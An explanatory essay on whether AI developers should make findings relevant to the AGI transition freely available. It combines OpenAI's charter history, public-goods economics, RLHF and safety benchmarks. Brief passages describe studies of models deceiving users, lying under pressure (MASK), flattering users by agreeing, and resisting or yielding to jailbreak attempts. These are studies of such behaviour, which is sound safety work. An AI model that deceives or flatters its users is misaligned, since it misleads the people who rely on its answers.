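# AI research as a public good: should findings that help society through the transition to AGI be freely available?

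## The promise and the question

In 2018 OpenAI, then a nonprofit artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory, published its Charter, a one-page statement of principles that committed it to providing "public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep anyone from using. The promise raises the question of whether every company that builds advanced AI should make the findings that would help society through the arrival of AGI free for anyone to read and use.

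OpenAI explained that in 2018, providing public goods included publishing most of its AI research. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing" in the future, but also to make it more important to share "safety, policy, and standards research".

OpenAI can therefore publish less than it did in 2018 without breaking its promise, but it would break it if it also shared less safety, policy and standards research. Readers easily miss this second part. The *OpenAI Charter* entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, includes the full text, but its summary covers only the commitment to publish and the safety constraints on publishing. It omits the safety, policy and standards research, which OpenAI expected to matter more.

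The promise is also vague. OpenAI did not say how much research it would share, by when, or how it would tell safety research from the rest. It was more specific about another commitment in the Charter, to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first and to help it instead. It gave an example of what would trigger that duty, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Still, OpenAI also undertook to drive "the broad adoption" of safety research across the AI community, which favours a demanding reading of the promise, since other laboratories can hardly adopt research they have never seen.

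### What became of the clause

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles* (2026), which lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None includes a commitment to publish research. The closest is resilience, under which Altman writes that OpenAI will work with other companies, governments and society on new risks from AI, and expects periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" before going further. His wording allows for findings from this work to be either published or kept private.

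Altman does offer everyone use of the technology. The stated goal is to put general AI into the hands of as many people as possible, and OpenAI's *Public policy agenda*, from June 2026, likewise commits the company to making its technology "freely and safely accessible". This is a different promise from the one in the Charter. A person with a free account can use a model every day without learning how OpenAI trained it or which safety tests it failed.

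The change drew little notice. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026), published by Euronews, compared the two documents and noted that the promise to step aside for a rival was gone. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), from the German technology site heise, described a shift from long-term risk to present social and economic questions, such as who gains from automation. Neither article mentions the publishing clause.

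But OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter. A copy of the page from 24 June 2026, two months after Altman's essay, still has the clause word for word, and no report of its removal has appeared since. Altman also promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but the essay gives no reason for leaving publication out. The fairest reading is probably that the promise still stands but OpenAI no longer lists it among its guiding principles.

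The nonprofit that made the promise in 2018 is now the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a for-profit public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside its duty to investors. When OpenAI settled this arrangement in October 2025, the California Attorney General said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the state had secured concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and to put safety first. A year later, a critical campaign site, *OpenAI Report Card*, replied that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors sit outside the company's own board. This matters for the promise of public goods because most of the directors who would have to enforce it against the company's commercial interest also run the company.

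In practice OpenAI still publishes a good deal. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, of 26 October 2026, the company released three discoveries that its models had made in mathematics, computer science and physics, and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. These findings by AI enrich their fields, but a proof in complexity theory does little to help a regulator judge whether the model that found it is safe. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, of 30 November 2026, is closer to the second half of the clause. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose a starting point for shared safety standards. Some of what the Charter forecast has therefore happened, even though the principles of 2026 do not require it.

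### AGI, the transition and the developers

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter is a little stricter than the one above: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The difference between matching people and outperforming them matters little here, since society would have to adapt in either case. Both definitions are based on work, so a system could meet them without being conscious or resembling a human mind. On its home page in October 2026, OpenAI described AGI as something to which its research "will eventually lead".

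The transition to AGI is the period in which AI reaches and passes that level and society has to adapt. In its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued that this transition should be gradual, so that people, policymakers and institutions have time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. They would need information as well as time. A legislature with five years to write a law on AI still needs to find out what the systems can do, how they fail and which safeguards work, and most of the people who know are employees of the companies it would regulate.

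Those companies are the developers, meaning the companies and laboratories that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Charter is OpenAI's alone, but it raises the same question for every developer. If only one of them published what it knew, the public would still lack most of what the developers know.

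### Findings and weights

A finding is a piece of knowledge, for example that a certain training method makes a model less likely to deceive its users, that a model gave real help with a dangerous task in a test, or that one design learns faster than another. Model weights, by contrast, are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it.

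Debates about "open" AI often blur access to a model with access to the knowledge behind it, though it is possible to have either without the other. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) points out that many models released as open, such as Meta's LLaMA, come with restrictions on use, or without the training code or the data. Someone who downloads such a model can run it but may still not know how it was made. The paper also notes that access to the code and the knowledge does not guarantee that a reader can reproduce the model, because training a highly capable one takes resources that only a few organisations have.

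Anthropic protects its model weights but publishes safety techniques. It delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, and one of the two main reasons was to improve the security around its weights. In the essay that announced the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also counts it as a benefit that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. The difference in treatment makes sense because a rival that copies a safety technique makes its own models safer, while a thief who copies the weights gets the model itself.

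OpenAI's promise was about research, so both the promise and the question of whether developers ought to keep it concern findings rather than model weights. Arguments about releasing weights apply only in part, including those from the best-known early dispute, over the language model GPT-2. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and then released its weights in stages.

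### Where matters stand in December 2026

A few companies now have models stronger than any they have released, and AI does a growing share of the research inside those companies. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報) reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) that the internal measurements OpenAI published in November cover an unreleased model, and that the company's chief scientist thinks AI could greatly speed up the development of its own successors from 2027. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI names an automated AI researcher as one of its three main goals and expects that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. Anthropic's Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, and gave AI's part in building better AI, at Anthropic and across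 the industry, as one reason to slow down. When a company's unreleased models help to build the next ones, more of the important research happens where outsiders can't see it, so much of the knowledge about advanced AI stays inside a handful of firms.

### Three questions

OpenAI's release of its perplexity measurements is a useful small example. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published them on 22 November and explains the decision in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. Pachocki proposes it as a common yardstick that developers could use to compare their models and set shared safety standards. OpenAI had previously kept its own figures internal. Pachocki acknowledges that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but judges that the urgency of shared safety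 measures outweighs that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) on Don't Worry About the Vase, thanked OpenAI for sharing the information "at a real cost to itself".

People who argue about open AI research tend to run three questions together, and all three come up in this case.

One question is whether AI research is a public good in the economist's sense. The answer depends on what kind of thing a finding is and doesn't require a moral view. Any number of people can read Pachocki's figures without using them up, but until 22 November OpenAI easily kept everyone else from reading them, which suggests that the answer isn't a simple yes.

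Whether the research ought to be freely available, meaning published for anyone to read and use without payment or permission, is a moral question. OpenAI called AI research a public good, but that does not establish a duty to make it freely available, because economists do not use "good" as praise. A working recipe for a dangerous virus, once posted online, would be a public good in their sense, since it would serve any number of readers and be nearly impossible to take back. Those are also reasons never to post it. A dose of vaccine is not a public good, because a dose given to one person cannot be given to another and a clinic can easily turn people away, yet many people believe that everyone should have the vaccine free.

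Even if everyone agreed that developers should publish some findings and withhold others, they would still have to settle who should decide which ones. In November OpenAI made that decision itself. It weighed its own competitive position against a benefit to everyone else and chose to publish. If it had chosen not to, hardly anyone outside the company would have known there had been a decision to make.

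In *Our principles*, Altman concedes that key decisions about AI should not be "just made by AI labs", but he does not say whether the decision to publish is one of them. Amodei was more specific about Anthropic's risk reports and the documents that accompany its models, which run to hundreds of pages, conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, treats that sentence as an admission that a long report may be incomplete.

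Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI names four such organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It also sets out protocols for settling disputes, handling the evaluators' conflicts of interest, and deciding when they may publish. Under this kind of arrangement, the developer is no longer the only party that knows what it has left out, but how much the public learns depends on the publication rules.

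## What makes a research finding a public good

Economists define a public good as one that is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning it is hard to keep anyone from using it. National defence is an example, because protecting a new resident leaves the others no less protected, and the army could not exclude that resident. A grain of rice has neither property, since only one person can eat it and its owner can lock it in a cupboard.

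Textbooks usually credit the definition to the economist Paul Samuelson, who supplied only half of it. In a three-page paper of 1954, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* quotes, Samuelson defined a collective good as one that each person can consume with "no subtractions" from what others consume. That is non-rivalry alone. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, traces the other half to Richard Musgrave, who noticed in a footnote of 1939 that people who will share in a service anyway have a reason to cut their contribution to it. Musgrave set the two properties side by side in a paper published in 1969. The table that now sorts goods by them first appeared in a book that he wrote with Peggy Musgrave in 1973. Here it is with an everyday example and an AI example in each cell:

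| | Rival | Non-rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excludable | Private good: food; an hour of computing on an AI chip | Club good: a film in a cinema; a training method that a developer keeps secret |
| Non-excludable | Common-pool good: fish in the open sea; the capacity of a free website that AI companies' crawlers can overload | Public good: national defence; a published method for testing whether a model is safe |

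A finding is always non-rival, but whether anyone can stop others from using it depends on technology, law and the choices of whoever has it. OpenAI's perplexity figures went from being a club good to a public good when Pachocki published them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of radio, where broadcasters had no easy way to stop anyone from tuning in until digital technology gave them one.

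Samuelson and Musgrave disagreed for years about whether non-excludability or non-rivalry matters more, and the answer matters for AI. Musgrave thought at first that markets fail to supply public goods because sellers can't exclude people who don't pay. Samuelson replied that exclusion is often wrong even where it is possible. In an unpublished 1959 draft, which Desmarais-Tremblay found in Samuelson's papers, he noted that the owner of an uncrowded road could put up a toll collector, and asked, "But should we?" Every driver the toll turns away loses a trip, and nobody else gains any room. By 1971 Musgrave agreed that non-rivalry was more basic.

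If they were right, a developer's ability to keep a finding secret isn't enough to rebut the case for sharing it. Secrecy still deprives everyone else who could have used the finding, and the developer's own staff could use it just as much if it were shared.

### When a finding is worth its cost

Samuelson's paper also gives a rule for how much of a public good to produce. Marginal benefit (MB) is what one more unit is worth to a person, and marginal cost (MC) is what that unit costs to make. A baker should bake another loaf if some customer values it at its cost or more, because only one customer can eat it. With a public good everyone uses the same unit, so their benefits add up, and supply is efficient when

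MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where n is the number of people who benefit. Only the benefits need adding. As Macmillan's *Public Goods*, a textbook chapter, points out, people consume a public good simultaneously, but it doesn't follow that they produce it simultaneously, so its cost is like that of any other good.

In a hypothetical example, a safety finding, such as a way to detect when a model is deceiving its user, costs $10 million to produce and is worth $3 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $15 million, so the finding is worth producing. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose $7 million, so none of them does.

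The five developers could split the cost at 2 each, and each would come out 1 ahead. But each would do better still by letting the other four pay, which economists call free riding. Those four would pay 2.5 each and gain 0.5, while the free rider would get the full 3 for nothing. With two free riders, the project would fail, because the remaining three would have to pay 3.33 each for something worth 3. If all five wait for the others to pay, nobody produces the finding, even though they all want it.

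The rule also determines when to stop. Suppose the researchers could improve the detector in further rounds of work, each costing another 10, and a second round is worth 2 to each developer and a third is worth 1. The second round is worth 10 in total, which just covers its cost. The third is worth only 5, so it isn't worth doing, at least for the developers.

People free ride less than this reasoning suggests. In a typical experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, students each receive a sum of money, such as €10, and decide privately how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. With ten players, a student gets back only 20 cents of each euro they put in, so a purely selfish player gives nothing. Yet the group usually contributes between 40% and 60% of the amount that would be best for the group. Contributions fall as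 the players repeat the game, though not to zero, and rise when the players can talk face to face. Five developers whose executives know one another may find it easier to talk than a room of students would, but they are also business competitors, which may make them less willing to contribute.

So far the example has counted only the detector's value to the five developers, which is 15. Suppose it is also worth 40 to the public, spread over millions of people who each run a slightly smaller risk of being deceived. The total is then 55. Even if the developers cooperated perfectly, they would never pay more than 15, so they would turn down an equally useful finding that cost 20, although society would get back almost three times the money.

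Richard Nelson made the same kind of argument about basic science in 1959: a company that pays for research captures only part of its value to society, so companies left to themselves do too little of it. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, he returned to that paper and stressed that nobody can predict the often wide range of inventions a basic result will make possible. For that reason he wanted such results in the public domain rather than under patent. He also conceded that the original paper was partly wrong on one major point, since companies have managed to patent some basic results. The invented example leaves out the unpredictability Nelson stressed, because everybody in it knows that the finding is worth 3. Real developers have to decide whether to pay for research before they know what they will find or who will need it.

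### Free use against paid research

Once a finding exists, it does the most good if everyone can use it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that information in general should therefore be free, apart from the cost of passing it on. He also saw that this "provides no incentive for investment in research". A company can profit from research by patenting the result or by keeping it secret and using it alone, but the better either method works, the fewer people can use what the company found. Arrow thought no private market could avoid this conflict. He noted that in an ideal socialist economy, the reward for an invention would not depend on what its users pay.

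Findings are also hard to sell. Suppose one developer produces the deception detector and offers it to the other four. They can't judge what it is worth until they know how it works, and once they know that, they have it. Arrow called this a fundamental paradox in the demand for information. Buyers can instead estimate a finding's value from what similar information was worth in the past, but then they will pay too little for an unusually good finding and too much for a poor one. A patent would help, since the seller could explain the method and still charge for its use, but Arrow doubted that the law could ever precisely define the boundaries of a piece of information.

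Research is also risky, and Arrow argued that insurers can't take on that risk, because a researcher who gets paid for failing has less reason to succeed. The best private remedy he could find was a large corporation that runs many projects at once, each small relative to its revenue, so that the successes cover the failures. A safety project inside one of the big AI developers comes close to that description. Running many projects spreads the risk, but it doesn't make the corporation take into account the benefits that go to everyone else.

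### How far secrecy works

Stiglitz's *Knowledge as a Global Public Good* describes a metal company that keeps the recipe for a new alloy secret. A competitor can analyse a piece of the alloy to learn which metals it contains and in what proportions, but may struggle to work out how it was made. The company can therefore keep only some of its knowledge from others, which is why economists often call knowledge an "impure" public good. Some companies prefer secrecy to a patent because a patent requires them to publish the details in exchange for a temporary exclusive right. Even the news that something has worked can be valuable. Once rayon existed, other chemists knew that a synthetic fibre was possible and had more reason to look for the next one.

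A released AI model is a little like the alloy. Competitors can question it, measure its abilities and learn that those abilities are possible, even if they don't learn how the developer trained it. Knowledge also leaks, as Arrow noted, when people change jobs and take what they know with them. Governments and companies have long tried to stop such leaks, without much success. Archibugi and Filippetti observe in *Knowledge as Global Public Good* that armies and companies create knowledge to use against their rivals but seldom manage to keep the benefit to themselves.

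All of this applies best to knowledge that its owner uses in a product. If a developer tests an unreleased model, finds that it gives real help with a dangerous task, and doesn't publish the result, competitors have no product to buy and analyse. Unless an employee talks, the result can remain a club good for as long as the developer likes. Developers can therefore probably keep bad test results secret more easily than good training methods, which is unfortunate because a regulator has more use for the test results.

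### Free to read but hard to use

Publication makes a finding free to read, but a reader may need much more than access to use it. Stiglitz compares knowledge to the water in a public lake. The water is free to everyone, and he doesn't think the cost of fetching it makes the lake any less public. The philosopher Angela Kallhoff, whose definition of public goods the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, takes a similar view of lighthouses. A lighthouse is useful only to people with boats, but it still counts as open to all because no one has restricted which ships may use it.

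Many AI findings are expensive to use. To apply a new method for monitoring a very large model, a reader needs skilled engineers, a lot of computing power and access to a model of that size. Perhaps a few dozen organisations can act on a paper describing such a method, though anyone can download it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that computing power, research funding and specialised talent are rival and excludable, even when the safety knowledge they produce is neither. It adds that the expertise to apply this knowledge is concentrated in a few institutions and regions.

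Some findings are useful even to people who have no computing hardware. A legislator, for example, can read the results of a safety test without owning any AI chips. People who could never apply a monitoring method themselves can also benefit from it, but only if developers read about the method and choose to use it.

### The best effort and the weakest

Samuelson's condition assumes that somebody has produced a certain amount of a good, and doesn't ask how the efforts of different people combine to produce it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer did ask, and distinguished three cases. Suppose that five developers put in efforts of 6, 3, 2, 1 and 0:

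- If the good depends on total effort, as clean air does, society gets the sum, 12.
- If it depends on the best effort, as the discovery of a cure does, society gets the highest figure, 6.
- If it depends on the weakest effort, as the strength of a chain does, society gets the lowest figure, 0.

The temptation to free ride differs across the three cases. If only the best effort counts, a developer that expects someone else to do better has no reason to try. If the weakest effort counts, a developer can't leave the work to others and still enjoy the result, because nobody else can make up for what it fails to do. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested all three cases in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found, as the theory predicts, the least free riding when the weakest effort counts and the most when only the best does.

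Finding a safety method is closest to the best-effort case. Only one team has to find it, and once that team publishes, everyone has it. A second team that repeats the work adds some confidence in the result, but much less than the discovery added. Free riding is worst in this case, so there is a real danger that every developer will wait for another to do the research.

Safety may instead depend on the least careful developer, if a single developer's failure could harm the whole world. Four careful developers would then protect nobody from a careless fifth. Fraud committed with AI tools, however, probably grows with the number of careless developers, so protection against it is more like clean air, which improves with each polluter that cuts its emissions.

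Where the weakest effort does count, publishing a method is not enough. In the deception detector example, even if someone has paid the 10 to produce the detector and published it, each developer that uses it gains 3 but loses 4 in sales because it slows the model down, so all five leave it unused. Yet if all five used it, the developers and the public would together gain 55, compared with a total of 30 for the research and lost sales. If the public's 40 depends on every developer taking part, it is lost when even one does not.

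The low rate of free riding in the laboratory is only partly reassuring, because it depends on everyone wanting the good enough to do their share. A developer that doesn't believe in the danger has no such reason to contribute. Publication still helps, because a developer that would never have paid 10 to invent the detector might use a free one if using it cost only 1 or 2. Developers that find even that too costly would use it only if something else, such as a law or pressure from customers, gave them a reason to.

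### AI safety as a global public good

Stiglitz calls most knowledge a global public good, because a theorem is as true in Russia as in the United States. He makes an exception for knowledge that is useful only locally, such as facts about one country's institutions or weather. By that standard, a method for detecting deception in AI models is a global public good, while advice on how one country's courts treat AI companies is not.

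In September 2024, scientists from China and the West extended the term to AI safety itself. They met in Venice for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series whose participants include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. Their statement, quoted at length in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, says that the global nature of the risks makes it necessary to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". It recommends an international body to coordinate national safety authorities, a requirement that developers show those authorities their systems will not cross agreed red lines, and global funds for independent research on safety and verification. It says these funds should eventually equal a third of global spending on AI research and development.

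None of these recommendations requires developers to make their own findings free to everyone. The developers' evidence would go to governments and auditors, and the funds would pay other people to do research. This is consistent, because the public good the scientists had in mind is a world in which AI causes no catastrophe. Nobody can exclude a country from that benefit in the way a developer can easily withhold its research. Other scientists have used "public good" to refer to knowledge. Blomquist and colleagues compare the Venice statement with the Manhattan Declaration, from the same month, which treats the scientific understanding of AI as the public good. They leave open whether safety knowledge is a public good in its own right or a tool for producing safety.

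The paper also applies Hirshleifer's three cases to AI. Shared standards for assessing safety need broad participation, as the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals did, because developers may otherwise move to wherever the rules are lightest. Basic monitoring is only as strong as its weakest link, so every country where people build or deploy AI needs some. The third case is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified. Breakthroughs there depend on the best effort, and the paper suggests concentrating resources on them and making sure everyone can get the results.

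The paper does not recommend particular policies, and much of it discusses difficulties with the idea. One is what the researchers call the "safety-capability paradox", in which some safety research also makes models more powerful. They think shutdown mechanisms and incident response plans are easy to separate from capability, but that making a model more reliable usually makes it more useful too. A government that shares such work may give a rival an advantage.

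Another worry is that if safety belongs to all of humanity, it can end up with nobody taking responsibility for it. A few companies and states create most of the risk, and each can shift the responsibility to others. This seems the most serious worry raised in the paper, since there are few enough frontier developers to name individually. The researchers suggest building up from national and regional rules, partly to keep it clear who is responsible for what.

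They also worry that poorer countries may see safety requirements as a barrier to development, as many did with limits on carbon emissions, and that companies may pay for less research if they expect to have to share the results. The second worry is the same conflict Arrow described. It is weaker when one party gains enough from the good to pay for it alone. Economists call a group with such a member a privileged group, and the paper suggests that a great power could play this role in AI safety. In the five-developer example, a developer to which the detector was worth 12 rather than 3 would pay the full 10 itself, and the others would benefit without paying.

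### Public goods and the good of the public

In everyday speech, a public good is something that is good for the public. Joseph Stiglitz, Dean Baker and Arjun Jayadev distinguish this meaning from the technical one in a 2017 article on patents that Columbia Business School republished. They call knowledge a public good in the technical sense, because an additional user adds no cost, and in the general sense, because more knowledge can improve people's lives around the world. Medical knowledge, their main example, usually fits both meanings, so the two are easy to confuse.

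In the technical sense, a public good can be harmful, like a virus recipe posted online. Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* notes that people's enjoyment of a pure public good may be "positive or negative".

Such harm undermines Samuelson's argument about the toll road. One more driver on an uncrowded road costs nothing because the other drivers lose nothing, and the argument assumes that nobody else does either. One more reader of a dangerous finding takes nothing from the other readers, but may seriously harm someone outside the group. The efficiency condition counts that harm as a negative benefit, and if it is large enough, the sum of the benefits is negative even for a finding that costs nothing to produce. We need evidence to know how often this is true of AI findings, because the definition of a public good doesn't settle it.

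Even when a finding harms nobody, the economics does not establish a duty to publish it. It shows that the deception detector is worth producing and that everyone should be able to use it, but not who should pay. If one developer had to produce it and give it away, that developer would lose 7 while its four competitors gained 3 each. A government could pay for it from taxes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers and economists doubt that a state may force people to pay for something merely because they will benefit from it.

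## Which findings help with the transition

In its Charter, OpenAI foresaw publishing less overall while sharing more safety research. A developer can do this only if it can tell one kind of finding from another. Krakovna (2016) made an early attempt at sorting in *Clopen AI*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. She divided information about AI into strategic information, such as a company's goals and forecasts, and technical information, such as papers, data and code. She drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that strategic openness probably does good in both the short and the long run, while technical openness does good at first but may later worsen the race between developers.

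Sorting findings by what they help people do is more useful than sorting them by whether they are technical. A method for catching a deceptive model and a method for training a stronger one are both technical, but the case for sharing them is very different.

### Four kinds of finding

A safety finding is a result that helps make AI systems do what people intend or makes them harder to misuse. It benefits AI users and anyone AI failures could hurt. It may also help people get around safeguards, and it may make models more powerful as well as safer. If only one developer uses the finding, only that developer's models become safer, so much of the value depends on other developers having it too.

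Evidence about risk consists of test results, incident reports and descriptions of practice that show how dangerous systems are and how well their developers manage them. Regulators, customers and voters gain most from it, because they have to make decisions about systems they didn't build. If the evidence is published, the developer may lose sales or face new rules, and a detailed account of a weakness may help an attacker. The developer already knows the results, so most of the remaining value comes from other people learning them. A technical test report might need only a few hundred well-placed readers, but outside experts can check one another only if they can all see it.

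Findings about social and economic effects cover how AI changes work, pay, education and public life. They could include a developer's records of which tasks customers hand over to its models. Governments, schools, employers and workers can all use such findings to plan. Publishing them mainly puts customers at risk, because it might expose their private data. This kind of finding gains the most from being widely read, because millions of people have to adapt and each makes separate decisions about training, hiring or saving.

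A capability finding is a result that helps someone build a more powerful AI system. Rival developers gain from its publication, and so do customers if better or cheaper products follow. The discoverer loses its lead, and the public bears the risk if powerful systems arrive before adequate safeguards. Publication can have a large effect even if only one developer with enough computing power uses the finding.

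One project can produce all four kinds of finding. This complicates the Charter's plan to share safety findings and hold back capability findings, which assumes that the two can be separated.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known result that belongs to both kinds is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Someone has to write the rule that sets the reward, but nobody knows how to write a good one for a task like cleaning a table.

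In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave both a safety reason and a capability reason to look for a way round this. A system can satisfy a crude rule without doing what people want, a problem they connected to worries about AI whose objectives conflict with human values. They also pointed out that many useful tasks have no simple rule, so a solution would let reinforcement learning do more.

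Their method ran in a loop:

1. The system acts, for example by playing a video game or moving a simulated robot.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that would explain the person's choices.
4. The system trains to maximise the predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies new clips.

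The predictor treats a person's choice between clips A and B as a matter of probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Here R_A and R_B are the total rewards the model predicts for each clip. Equal totals give A a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives it about 73%. Training adjusts the predictions to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which no one had managed to describe as a reward rule.

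Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that was good at continuing a text but unreliable at following instructions. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward predictor learned from the rankings. Finally, the model learned through reinforcement learning to produce answers that the predictor scored highly.

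The contractors preferred answers from a version of the new model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred the new one 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, the new model made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on tests of bias.

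This was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, which worked on making models do what people want. The test prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, so a better score meant both a better-aligned model and a better product. OpenAI then used RLHF in ChatGPT, which analysts at the bank UBS estimated had 100 million monthly users two months after launch.

### Christiano's defence and the replies

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published less than two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano (2023) defended the development of RLHF as safety work. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution and seen how it fails, and that several more ambitious proposals use the same ingredients. He thought the commercial effect was small, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and others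 would have developed RLHF once it was worth money. He also thought that holding it back might have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly. His "wild" guess was that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to around $10 billion of extra investment in AI and credited RLHF with at least half of it. The critic's apparently large disagreement with Christiano narrowed once they compared assumptions. The critic was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano accepted that an increase of 2% to 5% was plausible. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic thought it was 8 to 16 weeks.

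They couldn't settle how well OpenAI would have done without RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between a version of GPT-3.5 trained with RLHF and one trained without it. The critic pointed to Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which outsiders guessed had no RLHF. It behaved so erratically that the critic considered it commercially useless. Another participant answered that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, since the models may have differed in other ways.

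Another critic argued that if others would have invented RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they did harm. Christiano seems right to answer that most research only makes something happen sooner, which can matter a great deal, and that a harmful side effect still has to be weighed against the benefits.

The exchange is more about doing the research than publishing it. OpenAI employed many of the people who developed RLHF and could have built ChatGPT with it even if they had published nothing. The first critic observed that hardly any other laboratory had set up its own RLHF training by then, apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. If so, ChatGPT did more to spread the method in two months than publication had done in five years.

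### How far safety scores follow capability

A larger piece of evidence comes from benchmarks, the standard tests for scoring models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They used each model's position on the first principal component, the single scale along which the models differed most, as its capability score. This scale accounted for about 71% of the variation. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0%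 means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- |
| Whether a model's answers suit human preferences (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Recognising what is ethical (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
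| Not flattering the user by agreeing | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the benchmarks in the top three rows measure capability about as well as a capability test does. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined closely followed capability or computing power. They recommended that designers of new benchmarks report this correlation and look for safety properties that don't improve on their own as models get stronger.

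The models in that study are now very old, and later work has mostly followed the recommendation. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) split "truthfulness" into accuracy and honesty. They asked a model a factual question neutrally, to find out what it took to be true, and then put it in a situation that rewarded a false answer, such as writing a press statement for a client. Accuracy is whether the neutral answer is correct, and honesty is whether the model sticks to that answer under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute (the amount of computation used in training) correlated at 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty, so the old benchmarks had been rewarding models for knowing more.

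*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It took its capability measure from LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had classed an earlier version of the same ranking as an alignment benchmark, which suggests that the labels "alignment" and "capability" are a poor guide to what a benchmark measures.

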